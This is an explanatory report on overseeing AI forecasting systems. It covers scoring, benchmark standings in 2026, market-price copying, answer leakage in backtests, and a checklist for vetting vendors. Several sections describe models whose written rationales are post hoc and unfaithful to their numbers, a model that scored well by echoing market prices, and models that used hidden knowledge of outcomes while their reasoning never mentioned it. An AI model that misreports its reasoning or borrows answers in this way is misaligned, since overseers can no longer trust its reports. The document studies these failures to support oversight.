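# Overseeing an AI forecaster whose accuracy outruns its explanations

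## How an AI forecaster works and why its reasons may not match its numbers

An AI forecaster is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that gives probabilities for future events. Most such systems add search tools and combine several runs of the model. A user types in a question, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by a certain date, and some minutes later gets a probability and a few paragraphs of written reasons, called the rationale. By July 2026 the probabilities were accurate enough that the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, judged the best systems and the best human forecasters too close to tell apart. The rationales have no comparable record. Comparing forecasts with outcomes can show that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, but it can't show that the stated reasons produced the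 forecast.

### Questions, tournaments and scores

A forecasting question asks for the probability of an event, worded precisely enough that different people will later agree on whether it happened. FutureSearch's *Forecast*, the manual for a commercial AI forecaster, uses the example of whether the US Federal Reserve will cut rates by at least a quarter of a percentage point before July 1, 2027. A second sentence, the resolution criteria, specifies which announcements count. The question resolves when the outcome is known and someone can score the forecast. The manual tells users to copy these criteria word for word, because clauses that look like boilerplate often decide the result.

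Tournaments give many forecasters the same questions and rank them by score, because a hit rate alone means little. Anyone can be right every time about whether the sun will rise. The Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, gives people and AI systems about fifty questions a season. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in such contests.

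The usual measure is the Brier score. It takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and averages over questions. Lower is better, and, as Karger, Chen and colleagues note in *ForecastBench* (2024), answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. Here is an invented record of forty forecasts:

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Brier score |
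|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 10 | 7 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 0.33 |
| All | 40 | 15 | 0.18 |

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. This forecaster is well calibrated at 10% and 70% but overconfident at 90%. If it had given 60% instead of 90% on those ten questions, it would have scored 0.24 on them instead of 0.33. Calibration is only part of accuracy. Someone who gave all forty questions 37.5%, the overall frequency, would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.23, worse than the forecaster's record in the table.

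The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score by stating its true belief. If the belief is *q* and the stated probability is *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The second is the same whatever the forecaster states, so if an event has a true chance of 20%, even a forecaster who says exactly 20% receives an average penalty of 0.16.

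The same arithmetic shows that one outcome is weak evidence of skill. Suppose the true chance of an event is 20%, and one forecaster says 20% while another says 7%. Four times in five the event does not happen, and the 7% forecaster gets the better score, 0.005 against 0.04, even though its forecast is worse. In the long run the 20% forecaster leads by an average of only 0.017 per question, and it takes about 150 independent questions of this kind for that lead to reach two standard errors. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* observes that when the unlikely event does happen, an analyst cannot tell an excellent forecast from a failure of ability. Outcomes also arrive slowly. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* counts about 500 resolved questions in four years for the Good Judgment Project, the best-known human tournament.

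### A forecast for 2040

Some questions will not resolve for a long time. In his July 2026 essay, Alexander described asking FutureSearch's system how likely US respiratory infections were to halve by 2040, a question prompted by a new philanthropic project to end them. The system took five minutes and charged $8 to answer 7%, with 212 sources and four reasons. First, more than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine work have failed. Second, the project's own plan puts products at least five to seven years away. Third, people may not bother with nasal sprays or air cleaning for a mild illness. Fourth, the US does not routinely count colds, so a halving might be impossible to verify.

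A second company's system, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the ambiguous wording. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can score the 7% until 2040, and all three forecasters could draw on much the same public record and would share its mistakes.

The reasons also do not determine the number. The rationale describes several requirements that must all be met. If four independent requirements each have a 51% chance, the probability of meeting all four is 7%. If each has a 30% chance, it is less than 1%. Phrases such as "extraordinarily high bar" fit both cases, so a reader could accept every sentence and still not know why the answer was 7% instead of 1%.

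### From question to number

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in enough detail to follow a forecast from start to finish. The rationale can stop matching the number at nearly every step.

The forecaster receives the question, its resolution criteria, and sometimes the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Adding that price improved the Bridgewater system's Brier score from 0.085 to 0.075 on one set of market questions, so the price affects forecasts. A rationale can still discuss only the events.

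Next, each run, or agent, searches for sources, picking its own queries and using what it finds to choose the next ones. The resulting list of sources records what the agents found or cited, not necessarily what moved the forecast. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) sorted 1,456 rationales for soccer forecasts by the kinds of evidence they mentioned, and cautions that a mention doesn't establish that the model used a source or that the source influenced the forecast. The same caution applies to the 212 sources on colds.

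The model then writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, and gives a probability. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the probability comes from that text by making a forecasting model answer before it had reasoned. A single pass without reasoning recovered most of the answers, and the confidence, that the model gave after reasoning at length. The reasoning added some accuracy, but much of it was closer to a post hoc rationale, written to fit a forecast that was already settled.

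A single run is also unstable because it may miss a key article or start from the wrong base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past). The Bridgewater system therefore makes ten runs. On one question set, the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140, against 0.1182 for a single run. According to *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), xAI's forecasting system reports the plain mean of eight runs. The mean may differ from every individual run's forecast, in which case no run's reasoning explains it.

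Seeing what a forecaster's answer depends on requires comparing several of its runs. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux as a sub-question on which a model's runs disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. For example, a model asked in advance for the cruxes in whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy named the airline's cash position. But if every run takes the same view of the cash, it isn't a crux. The runs might instead disagree about how much a rival's recent bankruptcy matters. Across 59 basketball games and 15 questions from Metaculus, the cruxes that models named in advance matched the real ones less often than a random shuffle would. The basketball result is cleaner because the same model predicted the cruxes and made the forecasts, using the same scouting reports. On the Metaculus questions, a different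 model predicted the cruxes and saw only the question's text. Predictions improved when the model could read one finished run, but they still missed many cruxes.

Some systems do more than average several forecasts. In the Bridgewater design, a supervisor, which is another run of a language model, reads the ten chains of thought, looks for disagreements and searches again to settle them. If the supervisor reports high confidence, its revised forecast replaces the mean. Otherwise, the system uses the mean, and the supervisor's written analysis does not affect the final forecast.

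The next step is a purely numerical adjustment. Language models tend to give forecasts too close to 50%, and Alur and colleagues correct for this with Platt scaling, which here means raising the odds to the power of √3. For example, if five runs gave 10, 12, 15, 18 and 45%, their mean would be 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and scaling would turn that into about 8%. All five chains of thought would have ended at a higher number than the one the user receives. The correction improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 on the same question set. But it is based on how models err in general, so nothing about colds or airlines could explain it.

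Caps are a similar case. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that 86% of the winning bot makers in a late-2025 tournament combined several forecasts and 38% capped extreme ones. The likely motive for a cap is insurance, since one misreading at near-certainty can wipe out a season's gains. FutureSearch's manual says its yes-or-no forecasts stay between 3 and 97%. (Alexander got 1% from the company's system on another question in July, so the cap is either newer than that or not universal.)

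According to FutureSearch's *World Modeling*, the company's system adds a step after its research agents finish. It reconciles their answer with forecasts on related questions, so a forecast can change because of research on a different question. The user sees a note on whether this step upheld or adjusted the raw forecast, and a list of the other forecasts it considered.

The user gets one number and one text. Alexander's text began "The agents' reasoning centers on", which suggests that it summarized several agents. Such a summary can represent every agent's reasoning accurately and still omit the averaging, scaling and cap behind the number.

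The gap between a forecaster's reasons and its numbers depends partly on its design. In *LEAP* (2026), a language model judges what each piece of evidence implies for the possible outcomes, and an explicit formula combines the judgments. A reader can then follow how the judgments produce the final number, although the workings of the model that made them are still hidden.

### What training rewards

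Developers can train a forecaster on questions that have already resolved, and the reward usually depends on the probability it gives. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses the proper score of the final probability as the reward, with nothing extra for the reasoning. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds a reward for format, based on whether the answer has the right layout, whether tool names are valid and, when the model keeps a notebook, whether the notebook agrees with the forecast. Suppose two runs on the same question both end at 7%, but only one explanation includes the factors that led to that forecast. If both runs pass the format checks, they get the same reward.

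The written reasoning can still improve the forecast. If writing out considerations leads to better numbers, training on outcomes will strengthen that habit. But training scores only the number, and one yes-or-no outcome is too noisy to show which step of an argument was sound.

In mathematics, a grader can check the steps for logical consistency. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) points out that forecasting offers no such check, because there is no single correct path to a probability. The study had models forecast past events while pretending not to know the outcomes. The models trained most heavily for reasoning wrote the cleanest-looking chains of thought, yet their forecasts differed most from those made in true ignorance. The study takes this as a sign that such training teaches models to rationalize. This evidence is suggestive and comes from a special case, but it is a reason not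 to assume that a clean-looking chain of thought shows how the model reached its forecast.

### Plausible, faithful and useful reasons

A rationale is plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its audience, and faithful if it reports what actually influenced the forecast. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, draws this distinction for explanations of language models in general. A rationale can easily have one property without the other. Readers can judge plausibility for themselves, but they cannot observe faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may give conflicting results.

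A forecast can be wrong even if its rationale is faithful or plausible. A faithful rationale can accurately describe bad reasoning. A plausible one can do more harm, because people often find a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong, according to studies reviewed in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026).

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its behavior on average, although about 7% of explanations from the strongest models led every predictor to the wrong answer. Human explanations are also imperfect. In an interview in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, compared human superforecasters to chess grandmasters who see the right move but cannot say why. He expects AI rationales to make less and less sense to readers even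 as the forecasts prove accurate.

Separately, a rationale is useful if it helps the reader do something better, such as catch a misread question or find a fact worth checking. The fourth reason in the colds forecast is useful whether or not it changed the forecast. If the US has no routine count of colds, the question may never resolve cleanly, and anyone planning to rely on it should rewrite it now.

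### What an overseer can examine

Scalable oversight means methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check. For example, users cannot fully check a forecast for 2040 from a system about as accurate as the best human forecasters, because the outcome is not yet known and few of them could produce a better forecast for comparison. How much an overseer can learn depends on their access to the system.

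Anyone can read the forecaster's explanation and find a factual error, a misread question or a citation that does not support its sentence. But reading cannot establish that the explanation is faithful to how the forecaster produced its number.

An overseer can learn more by rerunning the system. Repeating a question shows how far the answers spread, and changing the wording or removing a piece of evidence (an ablation) shows whether the number moves. At the price Alexander paid, thirty runs of the colds question would cost $240. The runs also have to be independent. FutureSearch advises switching off its reconciling step for repeated questions because later runs otherwise drift toward earlier ones. The number of runs needed varies. Reber and colleagues were still finding new cruxes after nine runs on a basketball game, while on the Metaculus questions the count leveled off at around five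 cruxes within twelve runs.

Inspecting a model's internals means reading its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Sarfati and colleagues did this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from activations. The probes tracked changes in a forecast far better than the written reasoning did. Probing requires access to the model's internals, which FutureSearch keeps private for its production system. An outside user who wants to know how the system arrived at 7% can therefore only read the rationale and pay for more runs.

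## Checking that the record of accuracy is real

A forecaster's record is easier to check than its reasons, because several contests collect forecasts before the outcomes are known and then publish the scores. In 2026 the best AI systems roughly caught up with strong human forecasters in these contests. How much to trust that result depends on who the humans were, how many questions each side answered, and whether the systems were really forecasting. A system can score just as well by copying a market price or using a leaked answer.

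### The standings in 2026

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, publishes 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from data series such as stock prices and economic statistics. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

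The human entry is the median forecast of superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Today's systems have answered none of those questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) describes the method. For a market question, the institute uses the market's Brier score as the difficulty. For a dataset question, it estimates the difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered. That links the humans of 2024 to the systems of 2026 only through a chain of models in between.

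The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) lists entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if both sides were equally accurate, was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for DeepMind's. Lightning Rod, which has its own entry in the contest, reports in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* that the superforecasters still held first place overall in early July.

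On the benchmark's market questions, Cassi's system ranked just above the superforecasters, which no AI system had done before. On its dataset questions, a preliminary table put 17 entries above the superforecasters, and the institute concluded that many AI systems are probably better than superforecasters at these questions. It noted that dataset questions suit language models because answering them well involves looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. Until those results are available, the comparison relies on forecasts from 2024.

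Metaculus puts humans and AI systems on the same questions at the same time. Its FutureEval tournament has a team of ten professional forecasters, or pros, whom Metaculus selects for their record on the site. As Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) explain, the pros had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. The AI systems, or bots, forecast in the last hour and a half and could not see what the pros had said. For each question the score is

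100 × ln(*b* / *p*),

where *b* is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened and *p* is the probability that the pros gave it. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the pros did, for example 57% instead of 70%.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
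| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports a p-value of 0.935 for the pros' lead of 0.26 points per question. The last interval in the table is calculated from that p-value. Four of the ten pros outscored every bot, and pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Only the strongest bots are close to the pros; a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

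The Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone, gives the most flattering and least precise picture of AI. Astral Codex Ten reported that humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's system came third. On August 20, with the summer contest still running, a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten. Those standings come from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen but still compares such results to exhibition matches. A large field can also make a rank look better than it is. A simple bot that Metaculus ran finished 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

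So the evidence shows that AI is probably ahead on questions generated from data series. It shows parity on market questions and against the pros as a team. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. The evidence supports "equal" well, but it supports "beat" only for the data-series questions and for some places in the Cup. The best individual pros were still ahead of the best bots in summer.

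### How many questions a comparison needs

A p-value of 0.935 means that the sample showed no statistically significant difference between two teams, which is weaker than showing that they are equally good. How informative this result is depends on how small a difference the sample could have detected.

Take two forecasters who answer the same questions, and on each question subtract one Brier score from the other. Suppose that the true average difference is 0.01 and that the differences vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.10. Over *n* questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.10/√*n*. To count as significant at the usual 5% level, the observed lead must reach 1.96 standard errors. Luck may push the observed lead below the true one, so the true lead has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the test to succeed 80% of the time. That makes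 2.8 standard errors in all, and therefore

*n* = (2.8 × 0.10 / 0.01)² = 784

independent questions.

Halving the difference between two forecasters' scores quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. In October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081. Detecting that gap of 0.02 would take 196 questions, and detecting a gap of 0.005 would take 3,136. Contests therefore become less able to rank people and AI systems as their scores get closer. A Metaculus Cup, with about fifty questions, can reliably detect only a lead of at least 0.04, twice the 2025 gap.

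The same calculation works on Metaculus's scale. The spring interval, from 99 questions, implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, so confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions. The summer result is compatible with either side leading by about six points, which is the difference between giving the actual outcome 66% and giving it 70%. Anyone relying on the word "parity" should allow for a difference of that size.

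These numbers are correct only if the questions are independent, and often the questions are not. One surprise from a central bank can settle a dozen questions about bonds, currencies and stocks. If questions come in groups of *m*, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the number of questions needed is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so about 2,900 questions are needed instead of 784. ForecastBench is exposed to this problem because its dataset questions can cover one series at up to eight future dates. The superforecasters also made all their forecasts in a single round, so one large event in late 2024 could have helped or hurt them on many questions.

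The top entry on a leaderboard is there partly by luck. Suppose 500 entries were equally good and their luck was independent. After 784 questions, each entry's average would have a standard error of about 0.0036, and the top entry would typically appear 0.011 better than it really was. That is more than the 0.01 edge the test was designed to find. Real entries share some of their luck because they answer many of the same questions. This reduces the effect but does not remove it, and companies often enter several versions of one system. Picking the winner on one set of questions and scoring it on another solves the problem. Metaculus does this with its bot team, choosing the ten members by their results on questions that the pros never saw.

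### Accuracy borrowed from market prices

Entrants in ForecastBench's main tournament see a market price with every market question. A market price is a forecast. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens trades at 36 cents, bettors put the chance at roughly 36%. These forecasts are usually good, so a system can do well by repeating them.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, gave forecasts almost identical to the market prices it had seen. It led all the AI entries on market questions in October 2025, ahead of several newer models, which made Bastani and colleagues suspicious. They found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. They concluded that copying the price works but is weak evidence of a model's own ability.

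Better systems use the market price more selectively. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (January 2026), Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe how Cassi's system makes its own forecast and then compares it with the market. If the two disagree strongly, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. The version with this step beat the version without it by nearly 0.01 Brier points. That difference is more than half the 0.017 points by which the best AI entries trailed the superforecasters at the time.

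In August 2026, *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), calculated what a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by copying alone. The calculation uses the benchmark's published data and its current scale, the Brier Index, which converts a Brier score *B* into (1 − √*B*) × 100. Answering 50% to every question scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster, market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
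|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price that entrants see | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's entry | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the test models did little better than answering 50% every time. With it, they did much better, but they would have done better still by copying it unchanged. The superforecasters also had the price, and one wrote that the current 36% seemed about right. Since everyone had the price, the entries at the top of the table differ in how much they improved on it.

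Dominus also tested whether each entry's difference from the market could be luck. Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, which meant that a single winning entry would need a p-value of about 0.0001. The closest were Cassi's entry, with a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters' median, with 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had named them before the analysis. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the beginning, but less convincing for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi's entry because it had come top of the same table, so its result still includes the luck of being the best of many.

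The figure of 442 also needs a qualification. Dominus describes it as a comparison with the price that forecasters were given, but the test uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, about ten days later. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843, so even a forecaster who copied the given price exactly would tend to score worse than the later one. A fairer comparison uses the older price, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) score no better than copying it would. The institute's posts confirm that entrants see a price about ten days old, and they are the source of the GPT-4.5 figures, but the count of 442 is Dominus's own calculation and does not appear in them.

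The same data show that Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is small. On the 57 resolved market questions from 2024, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a lead of 0.0173. Cassi led the market by 0.0220 on a different set of questions, which is 0.0047 more. With the standard deviation assumed earlier, detecting that difference would take about 3,500 questions, even if Cassi and the superforecasters had answered the same ones.

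Brier Index values from different dates aren't comparable either. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions, against 75.8 for the nearest AI entry. By August the superforecasters' score had dropped to 75.6, although their forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed. The score fell because the pool of questions had become harder, which lowered all the scores.

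The best evidence that an AI forecaster can add information to a market price comes from the AIA Forecaster, a Bridgewater system from Alur and colleagues. *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* reports that on questions from heavily traded markets, the system was less accurate than the price, but combining its forecast with the price was more accurate than using the price alone. A weaker forecast can improve a stronger one if the two make different mistakes.

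Suppose the avoidable part of the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability, averages 0.010 for the market and 0.015 for the AI forecaster. If their errors are unrelated, averaging the two forecasts reduces it to (0.010 + 0.015)/4, or about 0.006, which is better than either alone. If the AI forecaster instead only copies the market price and adds random noise, it can still score 0.015, but averaging the two forecasts then gives about 0.011, which is worse than the price alone.

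Users can therefore collect forecasts on questions that have a market price, wait for the questions to resolve, and check whether the average of forecast and price is more accurate than the price alone. If it isn't, there is no sign that the forecaster adds anything where a good market exists. A second run, with the price removed and market websites blocked, shows how accurate the forecaster is without that help. The second score is the relevant one for questions that nobody trades, such as respiratory infections in 2040, because market prices can't help the forecaster much there.

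Some anonymous entries on ForecastBench are within half a percentage point of the market price on more than half of their questions. This is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because half of all market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where independent forecasters would often agree too. A system might also have looked up a live price instead of using the one it was given. Only a run without the price can show whether the system relied on copying.

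### Good Judgment's objections

The sharpest criticism of the July results comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters. It has a commercial interest in the dispute, as do the companies that sell AI forecasts. Its arguments still deserve a response, and the institute had conceded some of them in its own post.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) first criticizes ForecastBench for comparing AI systems that keep improving with a snapshot of human performance from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly says that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It adds that rankings may change as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

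The company also objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Its researchers had found in randomized trials that teams do better than individuals. This could matter a good deal for ForecastBench, but a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier post pointed out that the human entry is the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one of its members. Dominus counts 39 superforecasters in that crowd. FutureEval is a cleaner test because its pros were current, could talk to one another and had three days per question. Their lead over the bot team was still too small to distinguish from zero.

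*Not So Fast* also cites Metaculus for the statement that pros had led the bots by a large margin in every quarterly contest. That was true of the four contests up to mid-2025, but the spring and summer 2026 results have made it out of date.

Another complaint is that some test questions are of little use to a government or company. For example, ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. A good record on such questions may not carry over to unusual ones.

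Good Judgment says nobody has established whether the leading systems forecast independently or repackage market prices. As evidence, it cites a Financial Times backtest that compared an AI forecaster, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onward, with controls to keep out later knowledge. By Good Judgment's account, the AI forecaster did only as well as the market. In its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, the AI forecaster reported relying heavily on market-based trackers. The superforecasters did better than the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI forecaster dipped below 90% before moving up.

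The result fits the other evidence on borrowed accuracy, but it is a small test. The Federal Reserve meets eight times a year, so the period covers about fourteen decisions. In September 2025 a forecast of 92% would have earned a Brier penalty of 0.0064 and a forecast of 100% a penalty of zero, so even this prominent example contributed little to the difference in scores. Good Judgment goes further and says that an AI tied to market trackers cannot resist a market's overreaction. The evidence for the tie is the forecaster's own rationale, which can mention a source that did not affect the forecast. Rerunning the forecasts with the trackers blocked would show how much the trackers influenced them.

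### When the answer leaks into the test

In a live contest, forecasts are due before the events happen, so the forecaster cannot have seen the outcomes. But the results take a long time to arrive, and nobody can repeat the contest later under the same conditions, because the web will have changed. Developers therefore also run backtests on questions whose outcomes are already known. A backtest can cover years of events in an afternoon, but it is useful only if no information about the outcomes reaches the forecaster.

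Several early claims that AI had matched the best humans came from backtests, and *AI Forecasting in 2026* explains why Metaculus distrusted them. In one backtest, by Phan and colleagues, a system scored 0.0934 on 177 resolved Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd. By the formula above, confirming a lead of 0.0018 would take about 24,000 questions. The system scored 0.0999, behind the crowd, until a final calibration step that nobody applied to the crowd's forecasts. Its searches may also have returned articles from after the forecast date, because Google's index sometimes has the wrong dates. The result did not hold up when another researcher informally tried the system on different questions.

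Metaculus considered the AIA Forecaster's backtest the most careful of the group. On two past rounds of ForecastBench, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median was 0.111 (lower is better). Alur and colleagues looked for leaks and found them in 1.65% of search results. If leaks were spread evenly, a forecast that drew on fifty search results would have a 56% chance of including at least one. A forecaster that scored 0.111 would improve to 0.108 if leaks let it get just 3% of its questions perfectly right. There is no evidence that this happened, but the measured leak rate is too high to rule it out. Alur and colleagues also ran a live test on 64 markets in August 2025, where the system scored 0.1002, but they said that 64 questions were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

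None of this applies to the ForecastBench and FutureEval results of 2026, which come from forecasts made in advance. The case for parity is much stronger now than when it depended on backtests.

Some testers have tried to stop leaks by telling a model to answer as if it knew nothing after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested this on nine models and 477 questions, and still found a 52% gap in performance between models given this instruction and models whose training had ended before the event. Models used what they knew even when their chains of thought never mentioned a later event, so an overseer who checks the reasoning for telltale dates and finds none has learned very little about whether there was a leak.

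Search causes a different kind of leak. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) explains that limiting a search to pages from before a certain date is unreliable, because publishers update old pages and search engines rank even old pages using what people later found important. A page about an obscure official may rank first because the official has since become president.

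The choice of questions can also give away answers, a problem Paleka and colleagues include in their catalog. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects only questions that have already resolved, and one asks whether a company will go bankrupt by 2030. If the company were still solvent, the question would still be open and not in the collection. So the answer must be yes, and a forecaster that has learned this pattern can score well without knowing anything about the company.

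Backtests that avoid these traps can predict live results. Foresight-32B, a forecasting model from Lightning Rod, scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions held out from its training, compared with 0.211 for a much larger general model. It later took first place in a live ranking for sports forecasts. *AI Forecasting in 2026* recommends backtests with strict cutoffs for this reason, though it notes that developers who run none have stayed competitive.

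An overseer who receives a backtest from a vendor can check it against these rules:

1. The model's training ended before the date of the earliest question, with some months to spare. Developers sometimes update a model after its official cutoff, so the tester should also ask it about events from the test period and see whether it knows them.
2. The forecaster searches an archive of pages saved before the forecast date. A date filter on a live search engine is not enough. Someone then reads a sample of the search results to estimate how many leaks remain.
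3. The tester picks the questions by the date they were written and includes every one whose deadline has passed. Questions that resolved before a deadline still in the future stay out.
4. The developer settles the prompts, the number of runs and any calibration step on other questions. If the AI forecasts get a calibration step, the human forecasts get one too.
5. The report gives the score with the market price, the score without it, and the score of the price itself at the moment of the forecast.
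6. The report says how many versions of the system the developer tried, and it groups related questions when it calculates the margin of error.
7. The same version then makes forecasts on new questions, and the vendor publishes them before the outcomes are known. If the live score is clearly worse than the backtest on similar questions, the overseer should suspect a leak and rely on the live score.

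## Deciding whether the record covers the question at hand

A forecaster's record is evidence of how accurate it will be on questions like those already scored. Most forecasts scored by 2026 were about elections, conflicts, sports, prices and economic statistics, and resolved within about a year. Astral Codex Ten called it foolish to doubt superforecasters on events of that kind, but noted that there is less data on long-term, society-wide or truly strange ones. A user with a question about 2040, or about what a policy would achieve, has to find out how much of the record applies, which is often very little.

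### Matching the question to the record

The user starts by writing down five features of the question. Here they are for the forecast that US respiratory infections will halve by 2040:

| Feature | What to write down | The colds question |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Time until the question resolves | 14 years |
| Domain | Subject, and how much data it offers | Public health, with no routine count of colds |
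| Base rate | How often events of this kind happen | Low; fifty years of vaccine work have failed |
| Conditionality | Whether the answer supposes some event or action | None as worded, but a donor wants to know what the money would change |
| Novelty | Whether past cases resemble this one | High; the project's products do not exist yet |

The next step is to ask the vendor for all its resolved forecasts and count those that share the features. Suppose a vendor has 2,000. Perhaps 300 concern public health, 40 of those ran for more than a year, and 12 of the 40 gave the event about 7%. None ran for more than five years. Even the 12 nearest matches are weak evidence of whether the vendor's 7% forecasts are accurate. If events given 7% really happen 7% of the time, there is a 42% chance that none of the 12 happened. If they happen 14% of the time, the chance is still 16%.

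Questions that depend on the same event should count as roughly one question. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 that considers the next US presidential election a coin toss, picks a winner anyway, and answers every question about 2025 politics as if that candidate had won. Half the time the guess is right, and its record might then contain a hundred correct answers about tariffs, appointments and budgets that all depend on that guess.

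If too few questions match, the user can drop a feature and count again, but only with reason to think that accuracy doesn't depend on that feature. Domain is rarely safe to drop. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, a study of language models on real-world questions, found that their forecasting ability varied sharply with the subject and framing of the question. The questions on forecasting websites are also a skewed sample, because they reflect what competitive forecasters find interesting.

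Users should decide whether the record covers a question before they see the forecast, so that they can't use coverage to dismiss unwelcome answers. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system gave the treaty a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander's own movement had put money and energy into such a treaty, and he decided that the question was outside what AI forecasters are probably good at. He admitted that he had rejected them the first time they really challenged his worldview. His judgment may well be right, since the treaty would be highly novel, but he made it after seeing the forecasts.

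### Long horizons

ForecastBench will eventually show how accuracy changes with how far ahead a forecast is made. For each dataset question, Karger and colleagues planned to collect forecasts for eight dates: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead, and one, three, five and ten years ahead. The superforecasters answered in July 2024, so their three-year forecasts can't be scored until July 2027, and their ten-year forecasts until 2034. As of December 2026, the benchmark therefore has no scored dataset forecasts made more than a year ahead, by people or AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* similarly observed early in 2026 that the resolved questions leaned toward short horizons and data-rich topics.

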